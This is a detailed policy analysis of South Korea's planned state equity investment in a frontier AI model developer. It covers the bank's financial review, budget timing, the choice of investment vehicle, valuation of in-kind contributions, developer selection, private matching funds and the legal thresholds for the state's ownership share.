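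The date alone is not suspicious, because the National Finance Act requires ministries to submit their requests by the end of May. But Ryu Je-myung said the ministry was still consulting companies and experts until the middle of June. On 2 July, the press reported a plan for 5 trillion won and 10,000 GPUs, and the ministry replied that the government had settled nothing, according to 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요* (2026). The cabinet approved almost exactly those numbers two months later.

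The May draft could show whether the ministry had fixed the sum before it finished asking for advice. It could also help check Bae's account of the switch from grants to equity. If the draft already proposed equity, the fear of favouritism would be a less convincing reason for the change. A draft that proposed grants would support his account and give him good reason to publish it.

### The Korea Development Bank's review

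Budget approval allows the ministry to invest but does not determine which company is worth investing in, or at what price. 안 reported from Ryu's briefing that KDB will carry out a financial review because the money is equity. The ministry has not published the terms of that review. Banks generally make much the same checks when they consider buying shares in a new business, and several of those checks would be difficult here.

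The reviewers would start with the business plan, asking who will pay for the model, how much it will cost to run and when income will exceed expenses. Forecasts for a frontier model are unusually uncertain because a competitor can release a better or free one within months. The reviewers would then estimate the company's value, which is easy while it is new and owns little besides GPUs but much harder once it also has a trained model and a team of researchers.

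The bank would also need to check the private investors. A signed contract to pay on a given date is much more reliable than a letter of interest, especially when the state's payment depends on matching money. The bank would also look at the applicant's debts and at any contracts through which the venture might pay its shareholders, for example for electricity or data centre space. Such contracts can move money out of the venture before it earns a profit.

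The review can hardly begin before companies apply, so it has to take place between the call for applications and the payment for the shares. The ministry has not said whether KDB would examine every finalist before a winner is chosen or only the winner afterwards.

Reviewing the finalists takes longer, but the ministry could then compare prices and avoid announcing a winner that the bank then rejects. Reviewing only the winner is quicker but weakens KDB's bargaining position. KDB is state-owned and the president appoints its chair, so it would find it awkward to refuse an applicant the government had already named national champion. The applicant would know this and have less reason to accept a low valuation. Since price is the main protection against a gift to private owners, the longer procedure seems worth a few weeks of delay.

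The ministry must also decide what an unfavourable review would mean. A bank normally asks whether shareholders will earn enough for the risk they take. Ryu and Bae justify the project mainly by its value to national security and industry, and most of that value would go to people who own no shares. KDB could reasonably conclude that the investment is commercially poor but that the government should make it anyway. If the bank stated the expected financial loss separately, rather than giving only a verdict of "pass", the Assembly could judge whether the security benefits were worth that much.

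### What happens after 2027

The Assembly has approved money for one year, 2027. The ministry may invest up to the approved amount but is not obliged to, and it could invest less if no applicant is good enough. The approval does not commit the state to invest anything in 2028. Korean law allows the Assembly to approve several years of spending at once for longer projects, but the ministry's final statement gives only a 2027 figure for the frontier project.

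A later Assembly cannot take back a completed investment by cutting the budget, so equity gives a developer more security than yearly support does, provided the payment arrives in 2027. If the selection or the KDB review runs late, the ministry may be under pressure to pay before the end of the year to avoid losing its authority to spend the money. It could protect the money by paying all of it into a new company or an investment fund in December, but it would then normally lose the control that paying in instalments offers.

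The bigger problem is that a frontier developer has to keep buying new chips, because its competitors keep training larger models on newer machines. If the GPUs bought for 3.85 trillion won remain competitive for three to four years, replacing them at the same price would cost an average of 1.0 to 1.3 trillion won a year, with the first replacement due in 2030 or 2031. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the venture never needs a bigger cluster.

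The timing is bad for the fund. The National Assembly Budget Office, which prepares the Assembly's own forecasts, expects 167.8 trillion won of above-trend revenue in 2027, more than the government does. It expects more in 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030, 임 reported.

Programme spending of 39 trillion won a year would total 117 trillion won from 2028 to 2030, less than the reserve of 129.2 trillion won. By this calculation, the fund could maintain its present programmes until the end of 2030 even without new revenue, as long as nobody spent the reserve on anything else.

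The frontier project already faces competition for the fund's money. The Assembly added a net 4.1 trillion won to the whole 2027 budget and covered the increase from the fund's savings. The government also plans to move 5 trillion won to a housing fund, and it may now use spare money to repay bonds. Some of the Assembly's additions, such as childcare subsidies and allowances for veterans, will need money every year. Voters are more likely to notice the loss of a monthly payment than a skipped purchase of GPUs, so the frontier project could easily lose out to these programs in a lean year.

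The fund's income and the venture's prospects also depend partly on the same market. Korea's chipmakers have prospered because companies around the world are buying memory for AI data centres. If that spending fell sharply, less tax would flow into the fund. Private investors would probably become more cautious about AI at the same time, and the state's shares would lose value. The venture could then need public money most when the government had least to spare. (Cheaper chips would soften the blow a little.)

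Saving some of the 2027 money for later would reduce this risk but leave less for the first model, and Ryu's main argument is that Korea has been spreading its resources too thinly. The government could instead publish a schedule of further investments, each dependent on the model's results and a vote in the Assembly. The schedule would not guarantee those investments, but it would show private investors whether the state intends to buy shares once or keep contributing, which they need to know before they match its first 4.7 trillion won.

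## Choosing the vehicle: a new joint company, a stake in an existing firm, or an investment fund

Private investors need to know what they would be buying shares in before they can commit money. 서 reported that the ministry had still not chosen a vehicle when Bae answered lawmakers on 23 October. It had announced no decision by 5 December.

The ministry could found a new joint company with private partners, buy new shares in an existing developer, or pay into a fund that buys shares. All three could finance the same 10,000 GPUs, but they differ in who owns the GPUs and the finished model, and who has a claim on them if the business fails.

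### How the money reaches the GPUs

The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, although contracts can change much of it.

| | New joint company | Existing developer | Investment fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the cash | From the state to the company, which orders the GPUs | From the state to the developer's general account, then to the chip supplier | From the state to the fund, then to one or more developers, which order the GPUs |
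| What the state owns | Shares in the new company | Shares in the whole firm | Part of the fund, which owns shares in the developers |
| Who employs the researchers | The company, or the partner that lends them | The developer | The developers |
| Who owns the weights | The company | The developer | The developers |
| What creditors can reach | Everything the company owns, but not its shareholders' other property | Everything the developer owns, including GPUs bought with the state's money | Everything the failed developer owns, but not the fund's other investments |

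Buying a stake in an existing firm is riskier if the firm has old debts, because some of the state's money can end up with its lenders. Suppose a developer owes its banks 100 won and has assets that would sell for 60. The state pays 100 won for new shares, and the developer spends the money on GPUs. If the firm then closes and the GPUs sell for what they cost, it has 160 won. The banks recover 100 won instead of 60, and the shareholders divide the remaining 60. The state's investment has therefore given the old lenders 40 won. A new joint company doesn't carry this risk because it has no old lenders.

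How well the second route works also depends on the firm, and the three remaining Dokpamo teams are very different kinds of organisation. SK Telecom is a listed telephone company, so a buyer of its shares would mostly be buying part of a phone network. The LG group founded LG AI Research in 2020 as a unit of its management institute, so LG AI Research had no shares of its own to buy.

Upstage, an AI startup, fits this route better, but the investment would probably be much larger than the company's value. If a startup were worth an assumed 1 trillion won and the state paid 4.7 trillion for new shares, the state would own 82% of it. If private investors also put in 4.7 trillion at the same share price, the state would own 45% and the original owners less than 10%. The startup would then effectively be a joint company, but it would still have its old contracts and debts.

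If the state invests through a fund, the fund's manager normally chooses the developers, negotiates the price and votes with the shares, under general rules the investors set in advance. The manager also charges a fee. At 1% a year, the fee on 4.7 trillion won would be 47 billion won a year, more than the 40 billion won at which the ministry valued six months of computing for a Dokpamo team.

With any of the three vehicles, the state could protect the GPUs from the developer's creditors by owning them and leasing them to the developer. NIPA already does something similar for other users. It secured 13,000 advanced GPUs in 2025 and planned to add 15,000 in 2026, according to Digital Today's *NIPA steps up national AI infrastructure expansion, adds 15,000 GPUs* (2026). If the developer failed, the state could lend the GPUs to someone else. Owning them would also make it easier for the state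 to reserve some for small companies and university laboratories, as Ko Byung-chul recommended to 김.

The chips account for 3.85 trillion won, most of the planned money. If the state kept them and leased them to the developer, it would invest less than 1 trillion won in shares. It would collect rent and get the hardware back, but it would own much less of the company if the model became valuable. That may be a sensible arrangement, but it differs from the one the ministry has described.

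### What a partner's model is worth

A joint company becomes complicated when partners want shares for something other than cash. Nam described a possible SPC that would involve the country's top AI developers, each of which could offer a model and a team of researchers.

In a hypothetical company with four partners, the state pays 4.7 trillion won and financial investors pay 3 trillion, all in cash. The anchor company contributes its existing model, which it values at 1.2 trillion, and a data-centre operator contributes space and power that it values at 0.5 trillion. If everyone accepts these values, the state and the private partners have each contributed 4.7 trillion won, and each side owns half of the company.

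If the model is worth only 0.2 trillion won to the new company, each partner's shares would be worth the amount in the last column of the table. The contributions in this example are invented, except the state's.

| Partner | Contribution | Agreed value (trillion won) | Share of the company | Real value of the shares (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Cash | 4.7 | 50.0% | 4.20 |
| Financial investors | Cash | 3.0 | 31.9% | 2.68 |
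| Anchor company | Existing model | 1.2 | 12.8% | 1.07 |
| Data-centre operator | Space and power | 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.45 |
| Total | | 9.4 | 100% | 8.40 |

The anchor company has exchanged a model worth 0.2 trillion won for shares worth more than five times as much. The state has lost 0.5 trillion won on the first day, enough to buy about 1,300 of the planned GPUs. Even though it paid the same price per share as everyone else, the state has given private owners the gift that equity was supposed to prevent.

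Korean company law has a safeguard against misvalued contributions in kind. Founders must list each one in the company's articles, with its value and the number of shares issued for it, and a court-appointed inspector or a certified appraiser normally examines the valuation. An appraiser can catch a careless or dishonest figure, but honest experts can still disagree severalfold about the value of an AI model.

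One method is to estimate the cost of rebuilding the model. The anchor's 1.2 trillion won is thirty times the value of one team's computing time in the third stage of Dokpamo. The anchor could reply that it also paid for salaries, data and many failed experiments. But if it was a Dokpamo team, the state lent it GPUs and bought some of its data. Counting those costs as the anchor's contribution would make the state pay for them twice.

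Appraisers can also value a model by estimating the income it will bring in, but the old model's contribution is hard to separate from the new one's. A company with 10,000 new GPUs would probably train a much larger model from scratch and use the old one for tasks such as filtering data. The old model may save the team some time without bringing in any income.

They can also look at market prices, but these work against an anchor that has published its weights, because anyone, including the joint company, can download the model for free. An anchor that released its weights under Dokpamo would have to base its price instead on the training code, the unpublished data and the experience of the people who built the model, which the company cannot get from the download.

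If several developers join, the dispute gets worse. The venture will probably build on one team's methods and have little use for the other teams' models. The owners of those models will still want shares, and may well compare their price with the anchor's.

### Researchers and data centres

The anchor's researchers may be worth more than its model, but a Korean stock company cannot issue shares for future labour. The joint company could instead hire the researchers and pay them in cash, although each would have to agree to move. The anchor could also transfer the entire business unit, and the valuation can then include the value of an established team.

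Secondment is the easiest arrangement to start. The researchers would work for the joint company but remain the anchor's employees, and the joint company would repay the anchor for their salaries. But the anchor could call its best people back, and the researchers might expect their careers to depend on the anchor rather than the joint company. The contract would also have to give the joint company ownership of everything the researchers create there, or the partners could end up in court over who owns the weights.

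Data-centre capacity has a clearer market price than a model, but that price can still be disputed. The third-stage Dokpamo loans work out at 6.7 million won per B200 GPU per month. A second estimate is based on "AI for Everyone", a 250 billion won programme to give the public chatbots and AI agents built on Korean models. 서 quoted an official who said that the programme's 2027 budget could rent about 2,000 B200s. If the whole budget went on a year's rent, each would cost 10.4 million won a month, but the true figure is lower because the budget must also cover other things.

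A partner that offered 1,000 B200s for three years could therefore ask for shares worth 240 billion won at the Dokpamo price, or up to 375 billion at the other price (both figures are calculations). If the partner offered only a building for the state's GPUs, the parties would have to price the electricity connection and cooling instead. Ko warned that the country also needs to secure power and water to run its AI data centres, so a site that already has both could be valued highly.

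The partner could avoid the valuation by paying cash for its shares and renting its capacity to the company under a separate contract. This is usually better, because the company can ask other data centres for competing offers. But an inflated rent would benefit the partner just as an overvalued contribution in kind would, and the other shareholders would find it harder to notice.

The state would have the same problem if it bought the GPUs itself and exchanged them for shares. Suppose it paid 3.85 trillion won for the chips and handed them over a year later. If they lost their value evenly over four years, they would then be worth about 2.9 trillion won. Private investors would want to value the state's contribution at the lower figure, and the Assembly would ask the state to account for the loss of nearly 1 trillion won. The state can avoid that dispute by paying cash when the company is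 ready to order the GPUs.

The partners can postpone some disputes over valuation until they have better evidence. The anchor could license its model to the company for a fee, or receive a small number of shares at first and more if its technology helps the new model reach an agreed score. These arrangements take longer to draft than a single valuation, but they do not require the partners to value the anchor's contribution correctly at the start.

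### The National AI Computing Center

The ministry has tried to create a joint company for AI before, and needed three tenders to find a bidder. On 22 January 2025 it announced the National AI Computing Center, a data centre that would sell computing power to companies and researchers. A special purpose company, owned 51% by public bodies and 49% by private partners, would build and run it. Asia Business Daily reported in February 2025 that the centre would start services that year and officially open in 2027.

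The first tender for the centre closed at the end of May 2025 and the second in mid-June, both without a bid. Private partners would have had to provide nearly half the share capital while public bodies kept the majority. The public side would also have had a put option, the right to sell its shares back to the private partners. If the centre had done badly, the partners could have had to absorb the public side's losses as well as their own. The centre would also have had to install AI chips designed in Korea, which were less established than Nvidia's.

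In September 2025 the ministry cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped both the put option and the requirement to use Korean chips. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* attributes the earlier failures mainly to the ownership split and excessive liability. The new call for bids ran until October, and the ministry expected to establish the SPC in the first half of 2026.

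A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, was the only bidder. It included Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT, and proposed a site in Haenam, near the south-western tip of the country. At a briefing on 21 January 2026, a year after the announcement, NIPA was still planning to help establish the SPC and start construction, according to Digital Today.

If the frontier AI venture also took a year to set up, a call for applications in mid-December 2026 would not produce a company until the end of 2027, when the ministry's authority to spend the first year's money would be about to run out. The computing centre lost several months because the ministry learned what investors would not accept only after two tenders had failed. The ministry could avoid a similar delay by showing investors a draft shareholder agreement before it opens the competition.

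The computing centre's smaller public stake is harder to copy. The state's contribution to the frontier project is fixed at about 4.7 trillion won. For the state to stay below 30% at the same price per share, private partners would have to contribute about 11 trillion won, by this report's calculation. Park Jeong-ha mentioned the same private sum in the Assembly, though the ministry has not confirmed it. The match may be a coincidence, or it could mean that officials have the computing centre's ceiling in mind. Equal matching would give the state 50%, close to the split that attracted no bidders in 2025.

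### A data centre has tenants

The computing centre's investors can expect rental income. A data centre can sign up customers before it opens, and a bank can lend against their contracts, the building and its power supply. If one customer leaves, the operator can rent the same machines to another.

A model developer has little of this security. Its main product is a set of weights, which a free rival model could quickly devalue. Banks are likely to lend less against them, so shareholders have to provide more of the money and bear more of the risk. Investors who refused to guarantee the public side's money in a data centre are even less likely to do so for a model developer. Yet giving up the guarantee would also cost the state more, because a failed model leaves less to sell than a half-empty data centre.

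If the model failed, the developer could recover part of its loss, but not all of it, by renting out its GPUs. At the price of the third-stage Dokpamo loans, 10,000 GPUs would bring in 800 billion won a year if customers used all of them all year. At that rate, recovering the 3.85 trillion won purchase price would take almost five years, even before paying for electricity (both figures are calculations). Vera Rubin chips should earn more than B200s at first, but rents fall as newer chips arrive.

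Government customers could replace some tenants. The AI for Everyone programme needs Korean models, and the consortia that operate it, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, could buy access to the frontier model. But even if the programme's full 250 billion won went to the venture every year, it would take nearly 19 years to match the state's investment, so the venture would still need a large private market.

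The failed tenders are also relevant to the conditions the ministry may attach to its money. Investors in the computing centre had to consider the cost of using Korean chips, and investors in the frontier venture might have to consider open release of the weights, cheap access for the public or a restriction on foreign customers. Each condition may be worth having, but it reduces what investors will pay, and a developer without steady rent has less income to cover the cost. The ministry would do better to publish all the conditions in the call than to add them during negotiations.

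### The National Growth Fund

The closest Korean precedent for the other two routes is the National Growth Fund, which the government launched in December 2025. It is meant to provide 150 trillion won over five years for industries such as semiconductors, batteries and AI, half from a state-backed fund at KDB and half from private finance. The plan allots 15 trillion won to buying shares directly in companies and 35 trillion to investing through other funds, with the rest for infrastructure and cheap loans. Its first candidate projects included support for Korean designers of AI chips and the National AI Computing Center.

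The direct investments take the second route, in which the state buys a stake in an existing firm. A public investor that joins a funding round can pay the price that private investors negotiated when investing their own money. That price is better evidence of fair value than an official's estimate, as long as the private investors have no side contracts that compensate them for a bad deal.

Relying on private investors to set the share price works less well at the size of the frontier project, because 4.7 trillion won is almost a third of what the National Growth Fund has allotted to direct investments in all industries over five years. If private investors pay 100 billion won for shares in a startup, their price is a weak guide to what the firm would be worth with 4.7 trillion won of public money, since it would then have a different business plan and perhaps a different owner. The ministry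 would need large private commitments in the same round, at the same price, before it could rely on the market's valuation.

The larger allotment for investing through other funds corresponds to the third route, an investment fund. Fund managers can spread money over many firms and expect the successful ones to pay for the failures. *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026) reports that the government is introducing a similar cycle in its research budget, with equity investments in regional research in 2027 so that it can recover the money and invest it again. A fund that backs a single frontier developer cannot spread its risk this way, and if the model fails, there may be nothing to reinvest.

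### When each route is the better choice

A joint company makes most sense if no single developer has everything the project needs and several firms are willing to pool their resources. It gives the state a direct stake in the frontier model without also buying into an existing firm's telephone network or old debts. But the partners should contribute mostly cash and agree, before they sign, on who employs the researchers and who owns the weights. If the anchor company insists on a large block of shares in return for its existing model, the joint company loses much of the advantage of starting fresh.

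Buying a stake in an existing developer is better if one firm is clearly ahead, earns most of its income from AI and has few debts. Its researchers could start work before the terms of a joint company could be agreed. The ministry would want private investors to set the price in the same round. If the best developer were a unit of a large group, the ministry could first ask the group to move its AI team, model and customers into a separate company. This would take time, but the state would then be buying a stake in the AI business alone.

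A fund is the natural choice if the ministry decides to back two or more developers, or to move its money from one to another as results come in. It could also help with the one-year budget, because the fund's manager could keep paying the developer in instalments after 2027. The fund's rules would have to state the conditions for each instalment.

A joint company is the closest of the three routes to what Ryu has described, with one anchor company, several participants and state resources no longer spread over competing teams. It is also the slowest to set up and the most exposed to disputes over non-cash contributions. If the ministry wants to choose a recipient in February, it should decide before the call whether to accept such contributions. Otherwise, applicants will value their models in different ways, and the judges will have to compare offers without knowing how much new money each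 contains.

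## Selecting the developer and bringing in private investors

The ministry plans to choose the lead developer in an open competition. Single companies, consortia and special purpose companies may all apply, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The ministry hopes startups, large companies, universities and researchers can all take leading roles. The teams that Dokpamo eliminated could probably apply too, since nothing Ryu said would exclude them. None of this is binding until the ministry publishes the call for applications.

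The matching condition could exclude many more applicants than the eligibility rules. If the ministry requires applicants to match the state's investment in full, each would have to raise about 4.7 trillion won privately, and few startups or universities could do that without a large company's backing. A lower matching requirement for small applicants would help only a little, since even a tenth of the state's sum is 470 billion won.

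The timing of investors' commitments also matters. If three consortia apply and each needs firm promises of 4.7 trillion won, together they must raise 14.1 trillion, mostly from the same few companies and banks. The ministry could instead shortlist developers on technical merit and then give them time to find the money. Investors could also promise to back whichever consortium wins, but they would then have little reason to examine any of them closely.

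Korean AI firms already work with their rivals. SK Telecom and Upstage are competing for Dokpamo's last two places, but both belong to a 14-member consortium that is building a cybersecurity model, according to Telecompaper's *SKT forms security AI consortium with major Korean cybersecurity companies*. 서 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정* that Upstage and Motif joined KT's consortium to apply for AI for Everyone, the public chatbot programme, and that LG AI Research joined Kakao's. Such an alliance would concentrate talent, as Ryu wants. But if all the strong developers join the same one, the ministry will have no rival offer to compare with the alliance's price.

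### Applying before Dokpamo ends

The two competitions overlap because the ministry had to wait for the budget vote but wants development to start quickly. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage therefore have to look for partners before Dokpamo's result. The Dokpamo judge's complaint to 이 about this order is reasonable, because a team that loses in February might find its investors backing out, and a winner might regret having accepted a small share of a consortium in December.

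An industry official whom Nam quoted in September wanted the new project linked to Dokpamo "by any means", because firms had put significant resources into the competition. The official also said people could take elimination as a sign of weak technology. Ryu later acknowledged this stigma.

According to Nam, Dokpamo's two winners may either join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. The original plan promised each of them 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. It is unclear whether a winner that joins the frontier project keeps its GPUs. Even if it does, its best researchers cannot work full time on both models.

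An appeal could also disrupt the timetable. The ministry rejected Motif's objection on 11 September, 24 days after eliminating the startup. If a losing team objected in mid-February and the ministry took as long to rule, the result would not be final until the second week of March, when frontier development is supposed to start. The ministry could reduce the problem by letting applicants revise their consortia for a week or two after the Dokpamo result. It could also leave that result out of the frontier evaluation.

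### Priority for Dokpamo's winners

The ministry has not decided whether to favour the two winners. Ryu said one reason to favour them is that they entered Dokpamo expecting certain benefits, and the government should keep their trust. But he also told 안 that consideration for two firms should not distort how the state allocates its resources. In 이's transcript, he added that any advantage would have to be fair to outside firms with better technology.

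Even a small bonus could decide the competition. In Dokpamo's second evaluation, 1.6 points out of 100 separated the three surviving teams, and 4.8 points separated first place from last. If the frontier scores were as close, a five-point bonus would lift the weakest applicant above the strongest. The bonus would also count the same achievement twice, because a good Dokpamo model already improves a team's technical score.

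The ministry would keep its promise better by providing the fourth round of Dokpamo support as planned. The winners would then receive what they competed for, and the ministry could judge every applicant to the frontier project by the same standard. If it still wants to reward the Dokpamo winners, it could use their result only to break a tie.

### Where the 11 trillion won comes from

Most people would take "corresponding" private investment to mean roughly 5 trillion won, less than half of the 11 trillion that Park Jeong-ha mentioned at the audit on 23 October. Seo's report of the hearing uses the total of 16 trillion won but does not name a document or official as the source. Bae neither confirmed nor corrected the figure in the reported answers.

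The figure may come from an earlier version of the plan, as the amounts were still changing in the summer. In July, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요* (2026) put the investment that Bae considered necessary at 3.5 trillion won, less than the September budget request allotted to chips alone. The figure could also come from the computing centre's 30% ceiling on the state's share. Until someone publishes the calculation, investors should treat the figure as a lawmaker's question, not as a target.

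It is hard to see how a developer could spend that much without buying more computing power. Suppose that each of the state's 10,000 GPUs draws 3 kilowatts, including cooling, and that electricity costs 180 won per kilowatt-hour. The power bill would be about 47 billion won a year. A staff of 500 at 300 million won each would cost another 150 billion. Together that is roughly 200 billion won a year, so a private contribution of 4.7 trillion would last more than 20 years and 11 trillion more than 50. (These are illustrative assumptions, not the ministry's.)

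Most of the private money would therefore have to go on chips or data centres. At the state's price per GPU, 11 trillion won would buy about 28,600 more GPUs. If computing capacity counts towards the match, data-centre operators could meet much of the condition with machines they already own. Otherwise, they would need trillions of won in cash.

No payment schedule for the private investors' 11 trillion won has been published either. If they paid in equal parts over five years, they would contribute 2.2 trillion won in 2027. The state would pay its full 4.7 trillion won that year, so it would supply 68% of the money in the first year, when the risk is greatest.

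### Who might invest, and why

No company appears to have publicly promised money by early December. The firms agreed with Ryu that Korea needed a larger project, but that did not commit them to investing in it.

Telecom and internet companies have the clearest use for the model, since they could build it into services for millions of customers. AI for Everyone gives them another reason to use it. Under its rules, at least half of the models in a service must be Korean ones that meet Dokpamo's standard, at least 30% must be Korean models from other companies, and no more than 20% may be foreign. These rules would keep foreign rivals from taking all of a strong Korean model's customers. It is unclear whether a telecom company that owned part of the frontier venture could still count the venture's model as another company's.

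SK Telecom told 서 that it already had experience of running a public AI service, its own model and data centres, which makes it a plausible anchor. Its other recent investment is a $500 million AI fund that it is setting up with a Japanese and a Taiwanese partner (Jhoo, 2026, *SKT, NTT, Chunghwa Telecom to jointly launch $500 mil. AI fund*), but eleven trillion won is about $8.1 billion, 16 times the size of that fund.

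Samsung and SK Hynix, the memory-chip makers, are more likely to have the cash. But they already sell memory to AI companies around the world and profit whichever model wins. They also have other plans to pay for. Dina (2026), in *South Korea AI investment*, reported a national programme of $880 billion for chip factories, data centres and robots. The 11 trillion won is less than 1% of that, so if the two companies are reluctant to invest, the expected return would be a bigger reason than the amount.

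Banks and investment funds would mainly want a profit, and they would compare the venture with other companies they could invest in. They may also want to sell their shares within a few years. A telecom shareholder, by contrast, gains if the model is cheap to use. The venture's pricing policy could therefore attract one group of investors and drive away the other.

Foreign investors could make the sum easier to raise, but Ryu has described the model as a national security asset and has not decided whether to admit them. Excluding them completely would be difficult because SK Telecom and KT are listed companies with many foreign shareholders, who would own part of the venture indirectly.

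Korean ownership rules would also affect who invests. A bank may normally hold no more than 15% of another company's voting shares. In a company with 9.4 trillion won of capital, that would still allow a bank to invest 1.4 trillion won, which is more than most banks would be willing to risk.

The rules for holding companies are a bigger obstacle, especially for an anchor. SK Telecom, a subsidiary of the holding company SK Inc., could buy a small, passive stake fairly easily. But if it controlled the venture's management, the Fair Trade Act could treat the venture as part of SK group. SK Telecom would then normally have to own at least 50% of it, or 30% (2.8 trillion of the 9.4 trillion won) if the venture were listed or qualified as a joint company whose partners cannot easily sell their shares.

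SK Hynix, one level lower in the group, has faced a stricter rule that required it to own all of any Korean affiliate beneath it. In late 2025, the government proposed relaxing this rule for advanced industries, so applicants should check the current law before they divide up the shares.

유's complaint that firms cannot yet see what they would gain is fair. A member of the frontier venture may have to lend its researchers to a company it does not control, so before agreeing it needs to know whether it will get the model's weights, a discount, early access or only shares.

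### Privilege and pressure

Park Jeong-ha objected that the venture could become a privilege for one group and that firms would feel pressured to invest in it. Both objections could hold if they apply to different companies. The anchor could gain the chips, the researchers and the prestige, while other firms paid for shares they did not really want.

Bae answered the first objection by pointing to the new call and the switch to equity. Neither 서 nor 이 reports a direct answer to the second. Bae promised more generally to consult the Assembly on how best to make the project succeed.

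The second objection deserves an answer because of Korea's history. In 2015 and 2016, large companies gave 77.4 billion won to two foundations after requests from President Park Geun-hye's office. When the Constitutional Court removed her in 2017, it found that these requests had violated the companies' property rights and their freedom to run their businesses. Unlike those donors, investors in the frontier project would receive shares. But 11 trillion won is about 140 times what the foundations received, and the science ministry also allocates the radio spectrum that SK Telecom and KT need, so their executives might find it hard to refuse an invitation from the ministry even if nobody threatened them.

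The ministry could reduce this danger by leaving fundraising to the applicants and keeping its own officials out of the meetings. Each investor's board could record why it expects the investment to benefit the company. Directors have reason to be careful, because a 2025 change to company law extended their duty of loyalty to shareholders. If few companies then invest, the ministry will know that the terms are too poor or the project too risky.

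Smaller AI companies worry about a different kind of privilege. Park Ji-hwan, head of the AI company ThinkforBL, told 김 that the government should correct any gaps in support caused by dividing the budget unevenly. An open call does not solve this problem, because almost every applicant will lose. Smaller firms will judge the project partly by whether they can use the winner's model and GPUs on reasonable terms.

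### How to judge a bid

A pledge's headline figure can overstate how much private cash is committed. Suppose a consortium announces 11 trillion won of private money. Of this, 2 trillion is cash under signed contracts, 4 trillion is backed only by letters of interest, 3 trillion is computing time valued at the operator's own prices, and 2 trillion comes from the National Growth Fund, half of whose money is state-backed. The consortium has only 2 trillion won of firm, private cash. A rival with signed contracts for 4.7 trillion would make a much better offer, even though its headline figure is less than half as large.

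The checklist below is a suggestion, since the ministry has not published its own criteria.

| Point | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | Signed contracts with amounts, payment dates and penalties | Letters of interest, or promises that lapse if another investor leaves |
| Source of cash | The name of the final payer, with any loans and public funds listed separately | State-backed money that counts as private |
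| Technical record | Independent test results, the largest training run so far and the people who ran it | Good scores on published tests, but key staff who have not agreed to join |
| Access for non-members | Written prices for the model and a reserved share of GPU time | Members that can refuse service to their competitors |
| Staged payments | Tests and dates agreed in advance, with the state and private investors paying together | The state pays everything first |

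Applicants' technical records need particularly careful review because Dokpamo's teams have used only about 1,000 GPUs, far fewer than 10,000, and larger clusters fail more often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Applicants should therefore show that their engineers can detect such faults and restart training quickly, since a high benchmark score from a much smaller cluster is weak evidence of that ability.

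Staged payments are hard to arrange because chips account for 83% of the planned public money. If the venture orders all 10,000 GPUs at once, the state can hold back at most 0.8 trillion won until it sees results. The venture could instead buy 2,500 first, for about 0.96 trillion won, and the rest after the team has successfully trained a smaller model. But the largest training run would have to wait for the later chips, which Nvidia might sell to someone else in the meantime. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve all 10,000 with the supplier and negotiate a right to cancel or resell the later deliveries if the team misses its first target.

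## What share the state would own and what it could decide

As of 5 December 2026, the ministry had not published the state's percentage share or any voting terms. But the sums that officials and lawmakers have discussed narrow the range of possible shares, and certain percentages have legal consequences under Korean law.

### How the share depends on the private money

In a new company where everyone pays the same price per share, the calculation is simple:

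state's share = state's money ÷ all the money invested

If private investors match the state's 4.7 trillion won, the state would own 50%. If they contribute 11 trillion won, the sum Park Jeong-ha mentioned at the audit, the state would own 29.9% (4.7 ÷ 15.7). Park rounded the state's money up to 5 trillion won, as 서 reported, which would raise its share to 31.25% (5 ÷ 16). The higher figure is probably just a result of the rounding, but it is above a legal threshold of 30%, while 29.9% is below it.

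The anchor company will probably want shares in return for its existing AI business as well as its cash. Any value the partners accept for that business reduces the state's percentage. The valuations in the table are hypothetical, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Cash from the state and private investors (trillion won) | No existing business | Business valued at 1 trillion | Business valued at 2 trillion |
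|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 + 4.7 | 50.0% | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| 4.7 + 11 | 29.9% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| 5 + 11 | 31.25% | 29.4% | 27.8% |

The table assumes that the anchor contributes its business in addition to the promised cash. If the ministry lets the anchor count the business towards the match, the state keeps its 50% but the venture gets less cash. If the business is valued at 2 trillion won, an equal match would bring in only 2.7 trillion won of private cash.

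The state's percentage would fall again whenever the venture sold new shares to other investors. Suppose the venture needs another 3.85 trillion won to replace its GPUs and raises it all from private investors at the original share price. A 50% state stake would shrink to 35.5%, and a 29.9% stake to 24.0%. If the share price had halved by then, the venture would have to sell twice as many shares, and the 50% stake would shrink to 27.5%.

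Korean shareholders normally have the right to buy new shares in proportion to what they already own, although a company's articles of incorporation can let it offer shares to outsiders when it needs finance or technology. To use this right to keep a 50% stake, the state would have to pay half of the 3.85 trillion won, and the Assembly would have to approve the spending.

Staff stock options would also dilute existing shareholders. A Korean company can normally grant its employees options on new shares worth up to 10% of the shares it has already issued. If the venture granted the full allowance and staff exercised every option, a 50% stake would fall to 45.5%. That dilution may be reasonable if it helps keep good researchers, but the partners should include it in their first calculation.

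### When the venture could become a public institution

Under the Act on the Management of Public Institutions, the finance minister may designate a company as a public institution if the state owns at least 50% of it. If the state owns between 30% and 50%, the minister may do so only when the state also effectively controls the company's decisions, for example by appointing its executives.

If the state matched private capital equally, the venture could therefore be designated even if the state never interfered. At 31.25%, designation would depend on whether the state had control, and at 29.9%, the state's shares alone would not be enough for designation.

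A 29.9% state stake would leave almost no margin below the 30% threshold. The Act adds the holdings of existing public institutions, including KDB, to the state's. If KDB supplied 10 billion of the 11 trillion won, the public side would reach 30%. State-backed money from the National Growth Fund could have the same effect. Keeping the venture below the threshold therefore requires checking whether each nominally private investor has state backing.

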